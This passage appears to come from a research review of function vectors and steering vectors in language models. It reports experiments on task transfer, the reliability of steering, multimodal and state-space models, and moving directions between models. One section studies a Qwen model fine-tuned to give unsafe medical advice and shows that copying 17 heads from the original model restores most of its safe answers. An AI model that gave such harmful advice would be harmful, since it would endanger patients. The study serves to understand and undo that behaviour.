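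Li and colleagues then trained classifiers on the other tokens and tested them on the final colon. The classifiers identified every task correctly except for some operations on lists, where accuracy was 75% to 81%, far above chance. The state at the letter A therefore contains information about the task in much the same form as the state at the colon. As with the concept vectors, researchers can read the task from the state at the A, but copying that state doesn't make the model do the task.

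A likely reason is that the token after "A" is always a colon, whatever the task, so the model doesn't need information about the task until one step later. The researchers similarly suggest that models avoid using capacity on a task before they need it. The separation is not complete, because when the researchers moved states from other tokens onto the final colon, the state from the colon after "Q" partly induced some tasks. This may be because the model has to predict the next input at that colon, and the task affects what kind of word that will be.

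Task vectors from prompts with more examples worked better on 12 of the 14 tasks. The other two were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. On these, the vector recovered less than half of few-shot accuracy even with 32 examples in the prompt, although the models' own accuracy kept improving with more examples. Counting may need several steps, spread over tokens or layers, that a single state doesn't capture. In the Qwen3 models, translating from English to French and picking the first of five items also stayed below half, so the same task can transfer well in one model family and poorly in another.

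The insertion point also matters in long answers. For some tasks that repeat one operation, a vector inserted once before the answer kept working to the end. When the answer combined different tasks, the later parts needed their own vectors, inserted at the commas. Inserting the colon's state there induced the next subtask less than 1% of the time, while inserting the state of the matching comma from a few-shot prompt did so 20% to 46% of the time.

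### Why function vectors failed in Gemma 3

Li and colleagues repeated these experiments with function vectors, choosing the heads separately for each task. In Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, they got the same pattern as with whole states. In Gemma 3, they could not get function vectors to induce tasks in zero-shot prompts.

Whole states from the same Gemma models did induce the tasks, so the signal can't be missing. The researchers suspect that the vector is too small for Gemma 3's residual stream, which grows strongly from layer to layer. Gemma models also normalise an attention layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so a head's raw output can differ greatly in size from what the head contributes. Replacing the whole state avoids both problems because the new state already has the right size.

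Other results fit this explanation. Lasnier and colleagues got Gemma-3-12B to translate whole sentences by adding head outputs at the heads' own layers, so the model can respond to signals from selected heads. The obvious next test is a search over strengths, but it may not be enough, because Da Silva and colleagues tried strengths up to 64 in Gemma 2 and the largest Gemma 2 model still did poorly.

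### Inputs that move the wrong way

All these figures are averages over many inputs, and an insertion that helps on average can make some answers less likely. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often this happens, though with vectors for an assistant's behaviour and not for few-shot tasks. They used 36 sets of questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. For honesty, the question might be whether the sky is often blue. For each question $x_i$, they recorded the model's state after the answer that shows the behaviour, $y_i^+$, and after the one that doesn't, $y_i^-$. The steering vector is the average difference:

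$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad \Delta_i = h(x_i, y_i^+) - h(x_i, y_i^-)$$

They added $s$ to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and measured whether the gap between the two answers' logits moved towards the behaviour. On average it did, but on about a third of the questions it moved the other way. The share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. A vector that had nothing to do with the behaviour would push roughly half of the inputs the wrong way, so in the worst datasets the method had failed completely. (Many of the shifts may have been too small to change the answer, since this measure counts any movement.)

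The vectors were more reliable when the individual differences $\Delta_i$ pointed in similar directions. They also did better when the states for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the direction of $s$. One measure of this is the distance between the two group means in units of their typical spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2\right)}}$$

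*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation also predict steering success across several model families. Both results are correlations, so neither shows that better separation makes steering work.

The consistency of a vector can also be a misleading sign of how well it works. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends the same experiments, Braun (2025) compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to compute a vector. When instructions set up the behaviour and the prompt left out the answer, ten pairs of prompts gave nearly the same vector as 500, but these vectors steered the model no better than those from the other formats. Among the month vectors, the most consistent were the ones that made the model do the wrong task.

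The seven kinds of prompt gave vectors that did about equally well on average, although some pairs had cosine similarities as low as 0.07. The vectors mostly succeeded on the same datasets, but often not on the same questions. The effects of some pairs on single questions were negatively correlated. Similarly, two vectors with the same average accuracy across templates could get different words right.

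Braun and colleagues expect their results to hold for function vectors but did not test this. The question can't be settled with the usual accuracy figures, because if a vector produces the right answer for half of the words, the other half may have moved towards the right answer without reaching it, as "wolf" did with the French vector in GPT-J, or moved away from it. Nadaf found that average accuracy almost never fell below the zero-shot level, but notes that individual inputs could still have been harmed. Researchers could check by reporting how often inserting the vector lowers the log-probability of the correct answer.

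Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes predicting whether a vector will work before an experiment by using the logit lens to check how often the correct answer is already the top word at some layer. Over 24 pairs of answer categories and five models, this measure had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering. The result seems to contradict Nadaf, whose vectors sometimes worked where the lens found almost nothing.

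Billa's vector, however, pushes the model towards one particular answer whatever the question, because it is the average state on prompts with that answer minus the average on other prompts. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, it worked only in late layers and had no effect in the middle ones. Function vectors, which specify a task, work in the middle layers and stop working near the top. The logit lens is a sensible guide to whether a vector can promote one fixed answer, but a poor reason to rule out a vector that specifies a task.

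## Vision-language models, state-space models and transfer between two models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from text-only transformers. Vision-language models also take images as input, so researchers can test whether head outputs carry a task that depends on an image's content. *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2024) used average head outputs in place of long lists of image-and-text examples. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Spatial Relations* (2025), Fu, Goldberg and colleagues applied the function-vector procedure to relations such as "above" and "left of".

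### Relations between objects in a picture

The first version of the study, from October 2025, used OpenFlamingo-4B, a small open model that joins an image encoder to a language model. The 2026 revision, *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, added Qwen3-VL. Each synthetic image shows six objects: a reference object, one object on each of its four sides, and one further away. A prompt contains four such images. For the relation "above", each image comes with the name of the reference object after a Q and the name of the object above it after an A. A fifth image comes with the name of its reference object after a Q, but no answer. The text never states the relation, so the model has to work it out from the images.

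Fu and colleagues ranked heads by average indirect effect, as Todd and colleagues did, but separately for each relation. In their corrupted prompts, every example shows a different relation. They built each vector from the top ten heads and added it to prompts with one image and no examples.

The vectors raised accuracy above the zero-shot level on both synthetic images and real photographs. In OpenFlamingo, vectors taken from synthetic images worked about as well on photographs as vectors taken from photographs. This is good evidence that the vectors transfer, because the two kinds of image look very different.

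However, accuracy was low. On synthetic images of ten new objects, the vectors scored 11% in one model and 23.3% in the other, compared with 9.4% and 21.3% with examples in the prompt. Naming one of the five other objects at random would score 20%. The examples hardly get the models to do the task, so matching the few-shot score means little.

The four vectors in OpenFlamingo are also nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.96. Their common part may just make the model name an object in the picture, which would raise accuracy without specifying a relation. The vectors in Qwen3-VL differ more, with similarities of −0.02 to 0.56. Measuring how often the "above" vector makes the model name the object below would show how much of the effect is specific to the relation.

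Fu and colleagues then trained the vectors on images without examples, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The trained vectors more than doubled zero-shot accuracy and beat prompts with four examples. But training can add information that didn't come from the heads, so this result is better evidence of what one added vector can make the model do than of what information the heads carry.

Fu and colleagues found that insertion worked best around layer 19 for synthetic images, and they inserted the trained vectors at layer 8 for photographs. Accuracy on synthetic images was highest with 6 to 12 heads and fell as they added more, up to 50. They explain that a very small set of heads misses part of the relation, while a large one adds unrelated outputs. The vector's length may also matter, since a sum of 50 outputs can be much longer than a sum of ten. Scaling all the vectors to the same length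 would separate these explanations.

The number of examples in the source prompts made little difference. Vectors from prompts with two and four examples gave similar accuracy, and those from prompts with eight were sometimes slightly worse. Fu and colleagues suspect that a model this small can't make good use of longer prompts. This fits their test on diagonal relations, where OpenFlamingo got 8.3% right with one example, 8.1% with four and 9.6% with ten.

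In that test, they combined the vectors for the four basic relations. Given one image in which object $y_1$ is, say, above and to the right of object $x_1$, they weighted each vector by how likely it made the correct answer:

$$v = \sum_t w_t v_t \qquad \text{with} \qquad w_t = \frac{P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_t)}{\sum_{t'} P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_{t'})}$$

They then added $v$ to the model's state on a new image. OpenFlamingo reached 16.8%, and Qwen3-VL reached 45.1%, compared with 28.7% when it had four examples. The gain is large, but it doesn't establish that the model combined two relations. The test images have an object in each diagonal position, so a model that followed only "above" would have two candidates and be right half the time. The mixture would have to beat the best single vector to show that the model used both relations.

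### Models that don't look back

A state-space model reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read, called its state, instead of attending to all earlier tokens. In place of attention heads, it has blocks that update the state and produce an output for the current token. Function vectors built from these outputs worked in the state-space model Mamba but had little effect in its successor, Mamba2.

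These results come from Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, who compared models with 1.2 to 1.5 billion parameters, including hybrids that contain both kinds of component. They added the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads at the heads' own layers. The table summarises the effect on tasks that draw on stored knowledge, such as capitals, antonyms and translation:

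| Model | Heads | Effect of adding the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 | Attention heads | Clear gain |
| Mamba | One per layer | Clear gain |
| Mamba2 | Several per layer | Little gain |
| Hymba (hybrid) | 25 attention heads and one Mamba head in each of 32 layers | Clear gain, mostly from attention heads |
| Zamba2 (hybrid) | 64 heads in each of 37 Mamba2 layers, 32 in each of 6 attention layers | Clear gain, mostly from attention heads |

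In Zamba2, most of the effect comes from the attention heads, though they make up only 192 of its 2,560 heads. In Hymba, adding the attention outputs alone didn't match adding both the attention and Mamba outputs, so the Mamba heads contribute too.

The Mamba result shows that a transferable task signal doesn't require attention. It is much weaker evidence that a small part of the model carries the task, because a Mamba "head" is the entire state-space output of a layer. Selecting a few Mamba heads therefore means selecting layers, which is coarser than selecting ten of GPT-J's 448 heads. Mamba also has so few heads that the top 2% contains none.

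Wang, Tse and Zhu suggest that Mamba2 learns from examples by some other mechanism, perhaps because each of its heads is too small to hold a task. But disabling its selected heads changed performance about as much as in the other models. A model may depend on heads whose outputs transfer badly, as with Pythia 2.8B, so the failed insertion is weak evidence that these heads don't carry the task. Mamba and Mamba2 also had different training data, so the architecture may not explain the difference between them.

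In every architecture, the effect of adding the averages depended on the type of task. Gains were smaller and less consistent on 16 tasks that require the model to understand a passage, such as detecting hate speech or judging sentiment, than on tasks that use stored knowledge, and in Qwen2.5 accuracy fell. The highest-scoring heads for the two types of task were mostly different, except in Mamba, which has few heads to choose from.

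*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) reports a similar weakness in larger transformers. Over eight text classification tasks, function vectors raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B only from 63.5% to 66.8%, while 30 examples in the prompt raised it to 82.7%. Function vectors improved Llama 2 (13B) by less than one point. Classification often uses labels chosen for one dataset, so the model may have no ability that a function vector could select.

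### Copying heads from the original model into a fine-tuned one

In a 2026 experiment, the activations came from a second model. The receiving model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, and the donor was the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both processed the same question, and the experimenter overwrote the outputs of 17 heads in the fine-tuned model with those of the same heads in the original. A language model then rated the answers to 36 new questions without knowing how each had been produced:

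| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| With 17 heads from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| With safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| With a single direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| With an instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |

The transplant is possible because the two models have a common origin. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Each head therefore has much the same role in both models, and each direction in the residual stream has much the same meaning. Vectors from a base model can work in its instruction-tuned version for the same reason. Two models trained from different random starting points don't correspond in this way, even if they have the same number of layers and heads.

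The search covered 784 heads and 224 slices of MLP layers. The experimenter used the LoRA weights to shortlist 200 of these units, then pasted in each one separately to measure how far it moved the model towards safe answers on multiple-choice medical questions. The experimenter then built a set from the best units, adding one at a time and keeping it only if it improved the set's score without harming answers to science questions too much. The final set had 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19, and no MLP slices. Like the learned mask for filter heads, this search can keep heads that help mainly in combination.

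The LoRA weights act on the MLPs, so the bad advice doesn't necessarily originate in these heads. The heads' outputs may differ between the two models only because the fine-tuned MLPs have changed the heads' inputs. In that case, replacing the outputs would block an error that began in the MLPs before it reached the answer.

The pasted activations are also less portable than a function vector. They come from the original model's run on the same question, without averaging, so they may already contain part of its safe answer. Hendel and colleagues used a dummy query to avoid this problem. Some improvement from pasting is expected, because pasting in every head and MLP output would reproduce the original model. The informative result is that 17 heads are enough to recover most of the safe answers.

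A more portable signal, the difference between the two models' states averaged over medical prompts, did worse. When the experimenter added this direction to the original model, the margin in favour of safe answers on multiple-choice questions fell from 25.1 to −0.2 logits, compared with 19.9 for a random direction of the same size. The bad behaviour transferred much less clearly to written answers. Of 15 answers, 9 were still safe and only 2 were unsafe, compared with 12 safe and 1 unsafe with the random direction.

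The experimenter's explanation is that fine-tuning reshuffled existing directions and added nothing compact that could be moved. Two papers give reason to doubt that this holds in general. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many cases LoRA fine-tuning essentially adds one constant steering vector. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning leaves strong biases in a model's activations that reveal what the training was about. So there may be a direction that the simple average missed.

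The rise from 3 to 27 safe answers is too large to be plausibly due to chance, so it is good evidence that a few heads can restore most of the safe behaviour in this model. The difference between 27 and 30 is too small to interpret. On another set of 30 questions, the patched model gave 25 safe answers and the original gave 22. A repeat on Llama-3.1-8B raised safe answers from 3 to 19 of 30, against 24 for the original, but only after the experimenter had tried 13 settings of the search. The experiment used one training method, one random seed and no human judges, so it can't establish how often this works.

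It also doesn't establish how specific the heads are to medical advice. Pasting them in widened the margin for correct answers to science questions by 4.3 logits, while pasting in 17 random units widened it by 0.2. The random units also had little effect on the multiple-choice medical questions, but the comparison of written answers didn't include them.

### Between unrelated models

A direction from one model can't go straight into an unrelated one, because their states can differ in length and use different coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore fitted a linear map between models by running both on the same neutral sentences:

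$$h_B \approx M h_A + b$$

If a direction $\delta$ is added to the first model's state, the mapped state changes by

$$\big(M(h_A + \delta) + b\big) - \big(M h_A + b\big) = M\delta$$

$M\delta$ is the corresponding direction in the second model. Sadeghi and Becker tested this on truthfulness and sentiment, with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They also transferred probes, which are directions that detect a concept instead of inducing it, using a map fitted in the opposite direction. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance. Steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds they had set in advance. The directions that detect a concept may therefore correspond more closely between models than the directions that induce it.

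Other studies report successful transfers. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used similarities between models' output vocabularies to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with vectors from smaller Llama models. The effects were mostly similar to those of the larger model's own vectors. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) moved a direction for step-by-step reasoning from a Qwen1.5 model to a model from another family, where it worked about as well as a prompt asking for such reasoning. These directions change a general way of responding, which may be easier to transfer than a specific mapping such as English to Spanish.

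Kwon and colleagues ran the closest test with few-shot tasks, moving task information from Qwen2.5-72B to Qwen2.5-7B through their shared vocabulary. The smaller model's average accuracy on eight classification tasks was 73.6% with its own task vectors and 80.0% with those from the larger model. On one task, sorting questions by type, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 71.2%. The larger model was also worse at this task when given examples.

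Kwon and colleagues compute a different vector for each query by multiplying the model's final state by a fitted matrix, and they add it after the last layer, so these are not function vectors in the usual sense. No later layers remain to carry out the task, so the matrix has to supply part of the mapping. This may be why the smaller model matched the 80.0% that the larger one reached with its own vectors. Unlike ordinary function vectors, these can transfer some of the donor model's ability. The models also belong to the same family.

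None of these studies moves the summed outputs of selected heads between unrelated models. Fu and colleagues compared which of four relations have similar vectors in OpenFlamingo and in Qwen3-VL. They found a correlation of −0.38, so the two models don't arrange the relations alike, which suggests that transfer could be difficult. But four relations give only six pairs to compare, and a linear map can stretch some directions more than others, so transfer could still work. A direct test would fit a map on neutral text, use it to transfer an English-Spanish vector, and compare the receiving model's translations using that vector, its own vector and a random one.
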